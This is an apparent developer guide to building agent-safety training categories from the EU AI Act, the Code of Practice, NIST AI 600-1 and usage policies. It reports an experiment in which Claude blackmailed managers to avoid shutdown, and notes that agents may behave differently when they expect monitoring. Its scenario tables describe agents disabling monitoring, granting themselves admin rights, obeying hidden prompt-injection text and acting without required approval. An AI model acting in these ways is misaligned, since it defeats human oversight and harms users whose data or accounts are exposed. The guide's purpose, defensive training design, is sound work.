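Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, which a developer must never generate as training data, even if the child is synthetic. The laws that implement the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse make producing it a crime. The AI Act exempts research and development before a product's release, but requires that work to comply with other EU law. Point (bb) has an exception where national law recognizes a "without right" defense. Recital 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two examples: the work of authorities in criminal cases, and red-teaming or evaluation to assess whether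 a system complies with the ban. Producing training data is not among them, and developers should not count on a court to add it.

The material is also a harm in itself. Lawmakers describe even wholly synthetic versions as a grave threat to children's rights, partly because they can normalize abuse. Training doesn't require the material, because the agent has to learn to stop before it calls a tool, and a short request that doesn't describe the material, followed by a refusal, is enough to teach that. This leaf category should have no violating trajectories, even with a dummy tool, because the text of a violating call could itself describe abuse. This rules out the paired trajectories used for other categories. It also limits reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts could contain such text.

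### What recital 12 asks of providers

Under the two new bans in Article 5, a provider is now liable if its system is intended to produce the prohibited material. A provider is also liable if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical modification, and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it. Most general-purpose image agents fall under the second case. A deployer breaches the ban on use only by using a system for the purpose of producing the material, so accidental generation isn't a breach by the deployer. It may still be evidence against the provider, because an accident that anyone can reproduce suggests weak safeguards.

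Recital 12 lists refusal training among the measures that safeguards could include, alongside cleaning data, filtering content, restricting use and detecting abuse. This is unusually direct support for the kind of data described here, but it has little legal weight. A recital is part of a law's preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles but which creates no duties of its own. A provider may choose other measures, and training a model to refuse does not automatically put the provider in compliance.

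The same recital explains when safeguards are adequate. They should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output, or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, in each specific case. They also have to take account of misuse that the provider knows about or could foresee, including attempts to get around the safeguards. For a training set, this has three consequences:

- The examples should include evasion, such as a request split over several steps or hidden in a file that the agent opens.
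- "Demonstrably" calls for test results for this category, not only an overall safety score.
- When users report a way around the refusals, the provider has to respond. New examples tagged with the report would document that it did.

The recital is also softer than the article. Article 5 refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital requires only a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. A provider that aims only for the recital's standard is relying on nonbinding text. It is also unclear whether cheap fine-tuning that removes a downloadable model's refusals is a "significant technical modification". The Commission may settle some of this in its guidelines on the new bans. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a draft is open for consultation until January 8, 2027.

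### The four systemic risks in the Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the code of practice applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, while the chapters on transparency and copyright apply more widely. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the safety text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters write that they assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Appendix 1.4 defines the four risks that those companies must assess if they sign the code. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, notes that providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

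| Specified risk | What Appendix 1.4 covers | Agent scenario | Compliant conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to acquire | A buyer without a license asks a purchasing agent to order controlled material | Place no order and alert the compliance team |
| Cyber offense | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | A user asks a coding agent to break into a hospital network | Decline, and offer help with defending systems |
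| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | A campaign worker asks an agent to send voters personalized messages with a false polling date | Decline, and offer a message with the correct date |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | An agent migrating a database finds that a monitoring tool slows the job and that it could switch the tool off | Leave the tool running and report the delay |

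Loss of control differs from the rest of the table because it describes the model's own conduct. Appendix 1.4 links it to deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The definitions of CBRN and cyber risk refer to "malicious actors", and the definition of harmful manipulation mostly concerns what a model enables others to do. The division isn't perfect, because CBRN risk includes accidents and an agent told to get a building permit might mislead an official without being asked to.

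In a misuse scenario, the user wants something harmful, and the agent should decline at least part of the task. In the database example, the user's request is ordinary, and refusing it would be a failure. The danger comes from a step the agent chooses, so the scenario needs a legitimate task, an obstacle, and a tool that would let the agent remove the obstacle by weakening human oversight. A filter on user requests would not catch this, so the labeler has to look for calls that disable logging, widen the agent's own permissions or copy the model elsewhere. Each of these could be a leaf category.

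Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment of this kind. Claude worked in a simulated company with a broad goal, such as promoting US industrial competitiveness. It learned from internal emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they canceled the plan, though no user had asked for blackmail. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite evidence that agents may behave differently when they expect monitoring. Loss-of-control scenarios should therefore avoid obvious signs of a test, and some should have versions with and without visible monitoring.

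Labelers can't apply the Code's definitions directly because a single trajectory rarely shows harm on the scale they describe, such as a large-scale attack or the manipulation of a whole population. An agent that breaks into one dentist's server doesn't fit the definition of cyber offense, but the developer will want that trajectory in the training data. The four risks work better as upper levels of the hierarchy, with leaf categories that describe single acts. The four risks are also useful for reporting. For example, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents model test results for the Code's risks together with the origin of each benchmark, missing results and known gaps in coverage.

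Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, including 14 capabilities and 10 propensities, or behavioral tendencies. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used such lists to label benchmark questions with a language model. Under its instructions, a request to write Python code for data analysis counts as tool use but not as cyber offense. Capability labels work for describing a test, but they make poor categories of harm for training because agents are meant to plan and use tools.

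The propensity the Code calls "lawlessness" is more useful. It means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. Although the law never binds the agent itself, this definition lets a labeler ask whether a human employee would break the law by making the same call. The category is far too broad to be a leaf, but the question would be useful in any definition sheet.

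The Code gives signatories reasons to keep a traceable category list. Under Measure 5.1, safety measures should withstand attempts to break them, and one example is fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. The report that a provider sends to the AI Office under Measure 7.1 must describe the training data and list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. A developer who maintains a hierarchy of categories already has most of that list.

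### What Annex III can supply

Annex III lists uses that make an AI system high-risk, in eight areas including education and the administration of justice. Nannini and colleagues match its entries to agents' everyday tasks. A recruitment agent that screens résumés falls under point 4(a), and a finance agent that assesses creditworthiness falls under point 5(b).

Annex III supplies settings for scenarios. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests whether language models can judge compliance with the Act, draws on uses such as hiring, dismissal, exam proctoring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. These also suit agent scenarios because an error can lead to someone losing a job or being denied a loan. In a coverage matrix, Annex III belongs under scenario types, not clauses.

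Annex III contains no rules of conduct. High-risk uses are legal if companies meet their duties, so a category called "high-risk AI use" would teach an agent to refuse lawful work such as sorting job applications. Annex III is also a poor guide to the severity of a single example. A recruitment agent that books an interview in the wrong week does little damage, even if the Act classes it as high-risk. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the risk levels rest on an abstract assessment by lawmakers and the Commission, and systems in the listed areas are only initially high-risk, because the Act allows exceptions.

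The rules for these settings have to come from elsewhere, such as data protection or discrimination law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) shows how to turn such laws into tests. It places agents in EU organizations and gives them harmless requests in six areas of law: data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection. The benchmark expands 60 initial prompts to 600. A program compares the arguments of the agent's tool calls with a rubric, so no language model has to judge the result. The benchmark covers only the first turn of each run, so it would miss violations that develop later. The same method could also produce checks for reinforcement learning.

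Annex III can still affect training indirectly, because a general-purpose agent can itself be high-risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues' summary, draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), an agent safety benchmark, argues that the draft guidance could make all general-purpose models high-risk. That seems too broad, since the Act applies the high-risk label to systems with an intended purpose and regulates models separately.

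A provider that excludes hiring from its agent's permitted uses might want to train the agent to decline to rank applicants, so that the exclusion holds in practice. That category would come from the provider's own usage policy, so its provenance tag should name the policy clause and give Annex III as the reason for the clause.

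## Deriving categories from the NIST Generative AI Profile

The Generative AI Profile describes harms that AI can cause or make easier and suggests what organizations could do about them. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, it contains no prohibitions for a developer to turn into categories, so the developer has to write the rules that the agent will learn.

### Twelve risks and 212 suggested actions

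NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, July 2024) applies NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, to models that generate text, images and other content. Both documents are voluntary.

Section 2 of the Profile defines twelve risks and explains each in up to about a page and a half. Section 3 lists 212 suggested actions under the framework's four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Every action has an identifier and tags for the risks it addresses. GV-1.3-005, for example, is the fifth action under the subcategory Govern 1.3. The numbering makes it easy to cite a section and an action in a provenance tag.

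Nearly all the actions are tasks for an organization, such as establishing a policy or documenting a test, so they count as provider duties under the three questions used to sort clauses. In the parent framework, Policy-to-Tests found only seven rules that could be checked from inputs and outputs. The categories therefore have to come from the twelve risks, while the actions help with test ideas and with running the project. MS-2.6-006 names five kinds of misuse that a system should handle properly: manipulation, extortion, targeted impersonation, cyberattacks and weapons creation. Each could be the basis for a family of scenarios. GV-1.3-005 recommends keeping an up-to-date hierarchy of risks, and MS-2.8-002 recommends documenting the instructions given to data annotators. A set of definition sheets would largely meet the second recommendation.

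It's safer to read the whole list of actions than to filter it by risk tag, because the tags are unreliable. The suggested action MS-2.10-001 is to attack a model to see whether it reveals personal information or a user's location. It belongs to the framework's subcategory on privacy, but its tags are Human-AI Configuration, Information Integrity and Intellectual Property, so a search for "Data Privacy" would miss it. Tags and identifiers are also written inconsistently. "CBRN Information or Capabilities" sometimes appears as "CBRN Information and Capability", and one identifier reads "GV4.3--001".

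### Sorting the twelve risks

In the table, "direct" means an agent can cause the harm, much as NIST describes it, with a tool call. "Rewrite" means NIST describes a problem with a model's text or with people's reactions to it, and someone has to work out how an agent would contribute. "None" means no trajectory would show the harm.

| Risk | Fit | What a trajectory could show |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Direct | A lab's agent orders a toxin's DNA sequence for a user without clearance |
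| Confabulation | Rewrite | An agent pays an invoice into an account whose number it made up |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Direct | A social media agent posts a threat against a town councilor |
| Data privacy | Direct | A clinic's agent emails one patient's file to another |
| Environmental impacts | None | Nothing a labeler could assess |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Rewrite | An agent offers a flat viewing to one applicant but not to another who differs only in name |
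| Human-AI configuration | Rewrite | An agent files a tax return that an accountant was supposed to approve |
| Information integrity | Direct | An agent publishes an invented news report under six false names |
| Information security | Direct | An agent tries a list of leaked passwords on a company's login page |
| Intellectual property | Direct | A coding agent copies licensed code into a client's product and deletes the license notice |
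| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Direct | An agent uses an image tool to make a nude picture of a real person without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Mostly none | A coding agent installs a package from an unknown source |

Even the direct risks have parts that no agent can carry out. Data privacy, for example, includes the use of personal data to train models, which is something the developer does. The last "direct" row also covers child sexual abuse material, where, as with the AI Act categories, no violating trajectories are allowed.

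**Confabulation** is NIST's term for false content that a model states with confidence. In a chat, this does harm when a user believes it, but an agent can also do harm directly by putting an invented value in the arguments of a tool call. The leaf category could be "acting on an invented fact". Part of it is easy to check, because every account number in a payment call should appear earlier in the trajectory, either in the instructions or in a tool result. A second leaf category could cover an agent that reports work it never did, such as a refund when the trajectory contains no refund call.

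**Human-AI configuration** is a looser fit. NIST's definition covers people who trust a system too much, avoid it for no good reason or become emotionally attached to it. A trajectory shows little about how much anyone trusts the agent, but it does show whether the agent left a decision to the person who was supposed to make it, so "acting without needed approval" is a reasonable category. NIST's definition doesn't mention required approval, so the provenance tag should record that the category goes beyond the text.

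**Bias** rarely shows in a single run. If an agent turns down one applicant for a flat, a labeler can't tell whether the applicant's name affected the decision. The developer has to run the same task twice with only the name changed, and the training record needs a field that links the two runs. Agents' behavior varies from run to run, so several pairs are better than one. Homogenization, where a model's outputs become too similar, appears only across a large number of outputs, so it isn't useful as a category of conduct.

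The "none" rows have borderline exceptions. If an agent with a cloud account started a hundred pointless computing jobs, the trajectory would record every one, and a labeler could judge that as overspending but not as damage to an ecosystem. Most of the value chain risk concerns how companies vet their suppliers. The unknown package is the exception, and it fits well under information security.

NIST also suggests that the risks can be grouped into malfunctions, misuse by people, and harms to society. Data privacy appears in all three groups, so the grouping can't form the top of a hierarchy in which each category has one parent. It is still useful for writing scenarios, because a privacy category needs some in which a user asks for someone else's records and others in which an agent leaks them by mistake.

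### From "information security" to three leaf categories

NIST's definition of information security covers both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. AI can make hacking, malware and phishing easier, including through "automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities". It also creates an "increased attack surface" that puts training data, code and model weights at risk.

The first step is to remove duties that only a provider can carry out, such as protecting model weights and keeping poisoned examples out of the training data. This leaves only the agent's own reaction to an attack in the second half. Section 2.9 of the Profile describes the most relevant attack, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the system is likely to retrieve.

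"Lowered barriers" describes a change in the world that a labeler can't observe, so each phrase has to be rewritten as an act. "Hacking" becomes probing a computer without its owner's permission, and "phishing" becomes sending a message while posing as someone else to obtain a password. The action MS-2.7-007, which recommends testing the system with simulated attacks, supports this choice because it lists both phishing content and prompt injection.

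| Leaf category | Observable call in a violating run | Compliant conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a system without permission | `scan_host` on `payroll-02`, when the client agreed to a test of `web-01` only | Test `web-01` and ask about the other server |
| Sending a phishing message | `send_email` with the sender name "Payroll Department" and a link to a copied login page | Decline, and offer to write a warning about such emails |
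| Obeying instructions hidden in retrieved data | `send_email` with a customer's passport, to an address found only in hidden text on a hotel's web page | Finish the booking and tell the customer about the hidden text |

A program can check the scan by comparing the host with the list in the instructions. It can also check the hotel case, because the trajectory shows where the email address first appeared. Phishing needs more judgment because companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as drills, and the tool call looks the same as in a real attack. The scenario therefore has to include a record of who approved the message. An approved drill makes a good compliant example.

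The hotel case is also a privacy violation, since a stranger receives a passport. A developer could give the trajectory both labels, but the information security label should depend on where the instruction came from, regardless of what the agent did next. If the hidden text had told the agent to book a more expensive room, no personal data would have leaked, but the agent would still have followed an instruction from a web page.

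The full provenance tag for that category would be "NIST AI 600-1, July 2024, Section 2.9, indirect prompt injection; MS-2.7-007".

### What the list lacks for agents

An office agent asked to tidy up a shared calendar might give itself administrator rights to finish faster. None of the Profile's twelve risks describes this well, because nobody attacked anything, no data leaked, and the calendar may be in good order. The Profile also has no entry for irreversible actions, such as when an agent with permission to delete old project folders deletes the only copy of a client's drawings.

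The gap is partly deliberate. NIST limited the Profile to risks for which evidence already existed and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. In mid-2024, few organizations had agents with much access to tools or data. The phrase "autonomous agents" occurs only once in the 212 actions, in MS-2.7-001, which lists them as a security threat alongside reverse engineering and model theft.

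A newer government document supplies a definition for the calendar case. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST and two US security agencies for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI in general.) It defines a "control incident", which a labeler can break down into four criteria:

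- The agent took a significant action.
- Neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.
- The action compromised a policy, control or security measure that the operator had imposed.
- The purpose of that measure was to limit the task or to ensure human oversight.

These criteria are a good basis for leaf categories such as "exceeding the authority given for a task" and "weakening human oversight". For the calendar agent, the observable call would be `set_role` with its own account and the value `admin`. If an agent gives itself new rights by following instructions on a web page, the case belongs under "hidden instructions" by the same criteria, since an attacker directed the action.

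Two of the criteria need adjusting for training. The agencies wrote the definition for managing incidents, where trivial ones can reasonably be ignored, but an agent should learn not to widen its own permissions even when the consequences are minor. The operator's measures can also be implicit. For example, few employers tell an assistant not to read the director's mail while looking for a meeting room. Labelers will disagree about unwritten limits, so it's sensible to begin with scenarios that state the limit and add the unstated ones once the definition sheet has enough examples.

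The definition does not cover the lost drawings, because the agent had permission to delete folders and so did not compromise any control. Such a deletion needs its own category, "irreversible action without confirmation", which is closer to OpenAI's confirmation policy than to anything from NIST. The violation would be a `delete_folder` call made without first asking the user. The environment has to show whether a backup exists, because deleting a folder that anyone can restore is routine.

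*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy of attacks and defenses, now provides a more detailed list of attacks on agents. NIST's bulletin on its release describes a new index of attacks on agentic systems that allows precise references. A developer could use the index to divide "obeying hidden instructions" into narrower categories. Entries may change after the comment period ends on December 18, 2026, so any tag should include the words "initial public draft".

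None of these documents formally extends the Profile, so each new category should have a tag naming its source document, even if it sits beside NIST's twelve risks in the hierarchy.

### Where the Profile stands at the end of 2026

NIST wrote the Profile under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. The revocation did not withdraw the Profile, which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still presented in 2026. Because using the Profile was always voluntary, the revocation makes little difference to a developer who needs a list of harms.

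NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the Profile's parent framework, now carries a notice that it is being revised. The notice cites the July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction mentions the framework but not the Profile. If NIST also applied it to the Profile, the entries most likely to change would be information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

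A developer shouldn't drop bias scenarios for that reason. Discrimination in hiring or housing is illegal in many places regardless of what NIST publishes, so a category that cites a discrimination statute alongside the Profile would still have a source if NIST removed its entry. Similarly, laws on fraud and elections cover some of the conduct under information integrity. Developers should also save a copy of the July 2024 text so that people can find the wording each tag refers to.

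Names have also changed. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, last updated September 30, 2026) uses the government's new term in its title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name, so anyone searching for updates should try both terms.

NIST has announced work on a profile for critical infrastructure, but its framework page mentions no profile for agents. NIST works on agents through a separate program, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which launched in February. The initiative has three parts: voluntary guidelines to support industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and agent identity. The identity work continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and receive authorization.

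A label such as "exceeding the authority given for a task" depends on the permissions in the trajectory. If standard formats emerge for agent permissions, a program could compare each call with what the agent was allowed to do.

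## Reading usage policies and merging the lists

Usage policies need less rewriting than the AI Act or the NIST Profile, because they already list specific things people must not do with a model. Merging them is harder, because several companies ban the same conduct in different words and with different exceptions. A developer who draws on more than one policy has to decide which clauses belong in the same category.

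### How a usage policy differs from a law

A usage policy sets rules for users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including companies that build on its model Claude and those companies' customers. It also makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. The policy therefore binds the furniture wholesaler if its agent runs on Claude.

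The rules are concrete. For example, Anthropic forbids installing tools that intercept communications without authorization, and a labeler could recognize such an installation in a trajectory. Other clauses, such as the bans on reselling access and on training other models on Claude's outputs without permission, mainly protect the company's business. A developer can usually leave these out of a hierarchy of harms, although an agent could breach some of them, for instance by opening a new account after a ban.

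A company can rewrite its usage policy at any time. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has 14 entries since February 2021. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act when it learned of a violation and now reserves it when it suspects one. Companies also interpret and enforce their own policies, so labelers have no court decisions to consult when a clause is vague.

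Many clauses permit a use under conditions. Anthropic lets an employer use Claude to rank job applicants if a qualified person reviews the ranking before anyone acts on it and the applicants know that AI was used. A leaf category called "ranking job applicants" would misrepresent this rule, because the violation is skipping the review or the disclosure.

### Three current policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, 2026, and OpenAI's on November 20. Google last modified its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) in December 2024. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google's announcement, describes the changes as simpler language and new groupings, with no new rules.

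| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Users answer for their agents' actions; a separate page gives examples | A separate page covers ChatGPT agent | No separate rule |
| High-stakes decisions about people | Need review by a qualified person, and disclosure | Need human review | Need human supervision if they materially harm someone's rights |
| Professional advice | Same conditions for legal, medical and some financial advice | Tools that give others advice requiring a license need a licensed professional's involvement | Bans deceptive claims of expertise |
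| Physical equipment | Needs a person who can stop it, and safety limits independent of the model | Needs human review for high-stakes actions, for example in critical infrastructure | No specific rule |
| Political campaigning | No general ban; bans deception and voter suppression | Banned | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes |
| Law enforcement | Bans making or suggesting decisions such as arrests | Needs OpenAI's approval | No specific rule |
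| Exceptions | Contracts with certain government customers | Case by case, for specific partners | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or substantial public benefit |

The pages on agents contain some of the most useful clauses. Anthropic forbids having an agent use stored credentials to open or change another person's account without authorization. An agent in a logged-in browser could do that with a few clicks and no hacking, so the clause makes a good leaf category.

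OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) tells users not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions. The newer general policy requires only human review for high-stakes financial actions. A developer should therefore record the agent page and its date, July 17, 2025, as the source of the trading rule, since the general policy would not support it. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists separate policies for business agents and for commerce, which someone who reads only the usage policies would miss.

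OpenAI's general policy suits agents better in one respect, because it covers "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions" and other steps, whereas Google's clause covers only decisions. For example, an agent might file a family's visa application without letting them check it. That submission could affect where they live, even though the agent made no decision about them.

### How AIR 2024 merged 24 documents

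The AIR 2024 taxonomy is a detailed public example of merging lists on a large scale. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) starts from eight government documents, which are the GDPR, the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and five Chinese regulations and standards. It adds 16 company documents from nine developers, which the researchers grouped into 13 sets. They left out frameworks for deciding whether to release a model, as well as policies they considered too general, such as Microsoft's and Amazon's.

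The method has three steps after the choice of documents:

1. Researchers read every line and marked each risk that a document explicitly named. They did this by hand and deliberately avoided language models, which might have invented content.
2. They grouped related passages and reworded them, so that a risk had the same name wherever it appeared.
3. They made the most detailed risks level 4 of the hierarchy, then grouped these into broader categories at levels 3, 2 and 1.

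| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total: 4 | 16 | 45 | 314 |

Building the categories up from the texts keeps unusual clauses from being lost, because each detailed risk is listed before anyone chooses the broad headings. It also makes the result depend on who sorts the risks, and the method section reports no measure of how often two sorters agreed.

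At least one placement is poor for training agents. The AI Act's ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social situation falls under hate and toxicity, in a category called "perpetuating harmful beliefs". But a sales agent can exploit a customer's dementia without expressing any belief about him. Anthropic puts exploitation under fraudulent and predatory practices, which fits better.

### The merging rule for professional advice

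The paper uses three clauses on unqualified advice to explain its merging rule. OpenAI's 2024 policy prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession, such as law, medicine or accounting. Another Gemma clause prohibited misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health and government services.

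The researchers compared these clauses by field. Law, medicine and finance appeared in both companies' policies, so each became a shared category despite the different wording. Accounting and government services appeared only in Google's, so they stayed separate. All of these belong to the level 3 category "advice in heavily regulated industries". That category is part of "operational misuse" at level 2, along with automated decision-making and the unsafe autonomous operation of systems.

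This works well for comparing policies, but it puts different acts in the same category. Suppose a pharmacy's agent tells a customer to double her dose before a pharmacist has seen the advice. That breaches OpenAI's 2024 clause even if the agent has said it is an AI. Another agent might claim to be a pharmacist but give only general information about the drug. That breaches Google's clause on expertise but not OpenAI's. A developer needs two leaf categories, "tailored professional advice without review" and "false claim of a professional qualification", with the profession stored in a separate field.

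OpenAI's later wording supports the split. The October 2025 version, as quoted by the website Practice Source, prohibited tailored advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The current version applies to people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others, so it no longer covers someone who asks about her own lease. The same bullet now also prohibits stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials.

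### Why 132 of the 314 categories add little

For privacy, the AIR 2024 researchers paired every unauthorized activity with every type of sensitive data, such as health data or location data, and got 72 categories at level 4. For discrimination, they paired every activity with each of 20 protected characteristics. The total of 60 implies three activities:

$$3 \times 20 = 60.$$

Together, these pairs make up 132 of the 314 categories, or 42%. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* defends the pairing as a way to make evaluations more thorough, but acknowledges that companies don't usually address all 72 privacy combinations separately. Thoroughness is a fair reason for the pairing in a checklist, and researchers later used the categories for a benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024.

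The pairs add few distinct behaviors to train an agent on. A letting agency's AI agent makes the same tool call whether it rejects a tenant because of her religion or her caste. If a developer wrote the same number of examples for each of the 314 categories, privacy and discrimination would get 42% of them simply because of how the researchers built the list.

It's better to make the activity the leaf category and store the characteristic or type of data in a field. The developer can still count the examples for each combination and notice, say, that no scenario involves caste. The values for the field should come from all the source texts together, because a single text may omit some. Anthropic's clause on discrimination, for example, names eight attributes but not age.

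A pair should have its own category when the rule changes with the characteristic. For example, an online wine shop's agent may have to refuse a customer because of his age, but it should never refuse him because of his religion.

### Gaps in 2024 and what has changed

Of the 13 sets of company policies from 2023 and 2024, only six explicitly covered the unsafe autonomous operation of systems. None covered harm to workers, although Biden's executive order named four such risks: undermining workers' rights, worsening job quality, undue surveillance and harmful disruption of the labor force.

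The current policies of the three companies compared above cover autonomous operation unevenly. Anthropic now has detailed rules for six kinds of physical action, including moving through shared spaces, giving a patient a drug and controlling safety systems. Whoever installs the equipment must ensure it has safety limits that work independently of the model. The requirement that a person be able to stop the equipment at any time is easier to turn into a rule for the agent's conduct. For example, a bakery's agent could breach it by starting an industrial oven after the only supervisor has logged off. OpenAI's policy addresses some of the same risks by requiring human review in critical infrastructure and for safety components of products. Google's policy still has nothing specific about machinery.

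The policies give workers some protection, mostly against unreviewed decisions. Anthropic requires review before AI output determines someone's shifts, pay or dismissal. OpenAI prohibits inferring employees' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and Google's rule on automated decisions includes employment. None of the three policies mentions worse job quality or large-scale disruption. A manager who reviews and approves an AI-written schedule that gives everyone worse hours has met Anthropic's requirement. Because President Trump revoked the executive order, a developer who wants a category for such harm should base it on labor law or its own policy.

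In 2024, only Stability AI's policy specified non-consensual nudity, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now all prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery. The other developers in the study may have changed their policies too, so anyone who uses AIR 2024 to find gaps should check the current texts.

### When clauses don't line up

Similar rules can differ in scope. Suppose an insurer's agent pays a claim in full without human review. Anthropic allows this, where the law permits, because the decision is wholly favorable to the customer. Google's clause covers only decisions that harm someone's rights. OpenAI's clause covers any action that materially affects a person's important interests, and its list includes insurance, so as worded it requires review of the payment. If the agent pays only half the claim, Anthropic requires review too.

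You can avoid most mistakes by tagging an example with a clause only if the example would breach that clause read on its own, or shows how to comply with it. The merged category can be broad as long as the tags on each example are exact.

A single clause can also name several harms. One bullet in Anthropic's section on fraud covers scams, extortion, phishing and malware, which need separate leaf categories. Each harm should have its own identifier, such as "fraud section, bullet 3, phishing". Anthropic and OpenAI don't number their prohibitions, so the developer has to number them in a saved copy. The developer also shouldn't base the hierarchy on company headings, because companies group harms differently. Anthropic puts phishing under fraud, while Google puts it under security.

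Rules can also overlap within a single policy. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company gathered rules on deceptive activity from its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation into one new section. But a bullet on fake personas in the disinformation section still covers much of the same conduct as a bullet in the new section. An agent that runs ten invented customer accounts to praise a hotel could breach both bullets, so the example should carry both tags.

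The most difficult case is when one text permits something that another bans. For example, an agent might write honest, personalized letters to voters for a mayoral candidate. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning. Rijo reports that Anthropic has dropped its ban on personalized campaign targeting, so its policy could allow the letters if the campaign obtained the voters' data properly. Always applying the stricter rule would teach an agent to refuse lawful work that its own developer allows.

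A developer that trains its own model should follow its own policy in such cases. Competitors' policies can help it find harms it has overlooked, but they don't bind it. It can record OpenAI's clause as "considered, not adopted", with the reason. A business that builds its agent on OpenAI's model must follow that clause because it has agreed to OpenAI's terms. Where a policy doesn't address an activity, as Google's doesn't address ordinary campaigning, the record should read "no rule found" rather than "allowed".

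### A merge that keeps every clause

The leaf category in this example is "carrying out an employment decision without human review". It has five source clauses:

| Source and version | Clause | What it covers | What makes it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic usage policy, November 12, 2026 | Human review requirement; high-risk area 7 | Screening, ranking, hiring, pay, shifts and discipline | A qualified person who can change the recommendation reviews it first |
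| OpenAI usage policies, November 20, 2026 | "Empower people", high-stakes actions | Steps that materially affect someone's important interests | Human review |
| OpenAI page on ChatGPT agent, July 17, 2025 | Section 4 | Automated decisions in employment | Human involvement |
| Google prohibited use policy, December 17, 2024 | Clause 1.8 | Automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights | Human supervision |
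| GDPR | Article 22 | Fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone | A human decision, or a legal exception |

The common element is that the agent carries out a decision before a person with the authority to change it has reviewed it. Anthropic's condition is the most demanding, so the scenario should make it possible to meet. The approval tool, which Article 22 scenarios need anyway, should return the reviewer's name and role and any changes they made.

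Three runs show how the tags can differ within the category:

| What the agent does | Label | Clauses in the provenance tag |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 40 applicants for a warehouse job and immediately emails rejections to 35 | Violation | All five, with Article 22 subject to a lawyer's check |
| Raises a shop assistant's pay on the basis of its own evaluation, with no review | Violation | Anthropic and both OpenAI clauses |
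| Ranks the 40 applicants, waits while a recruiter moves two of them up, then sends the rejections she approved | Compliant | All five, with Article 22 subject to a lawyer's check |

The pay raise has no Google tag because it doesn't harm the employee's rights. Anthropic's exemption for favorable decisions doesn't apply to the raise, since it covers insurance, healthcare and public benefits but not employment. An auditor who searches for every example based on Google's clause 1.8 will find the two warehouse runs but not the raise.

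In the compliant run, the rejection emails should also disclose that AI helped to rank the applicants. If they didn't, the run would still be compliant in this category but would violate another, "hiding AI's part in a decision". Anthropic's disclosure requirement would be the main source for that category. OpenAI's rule against concealing the role of AI might also apply, depending on whether failing to mention that role counts as concealing it.

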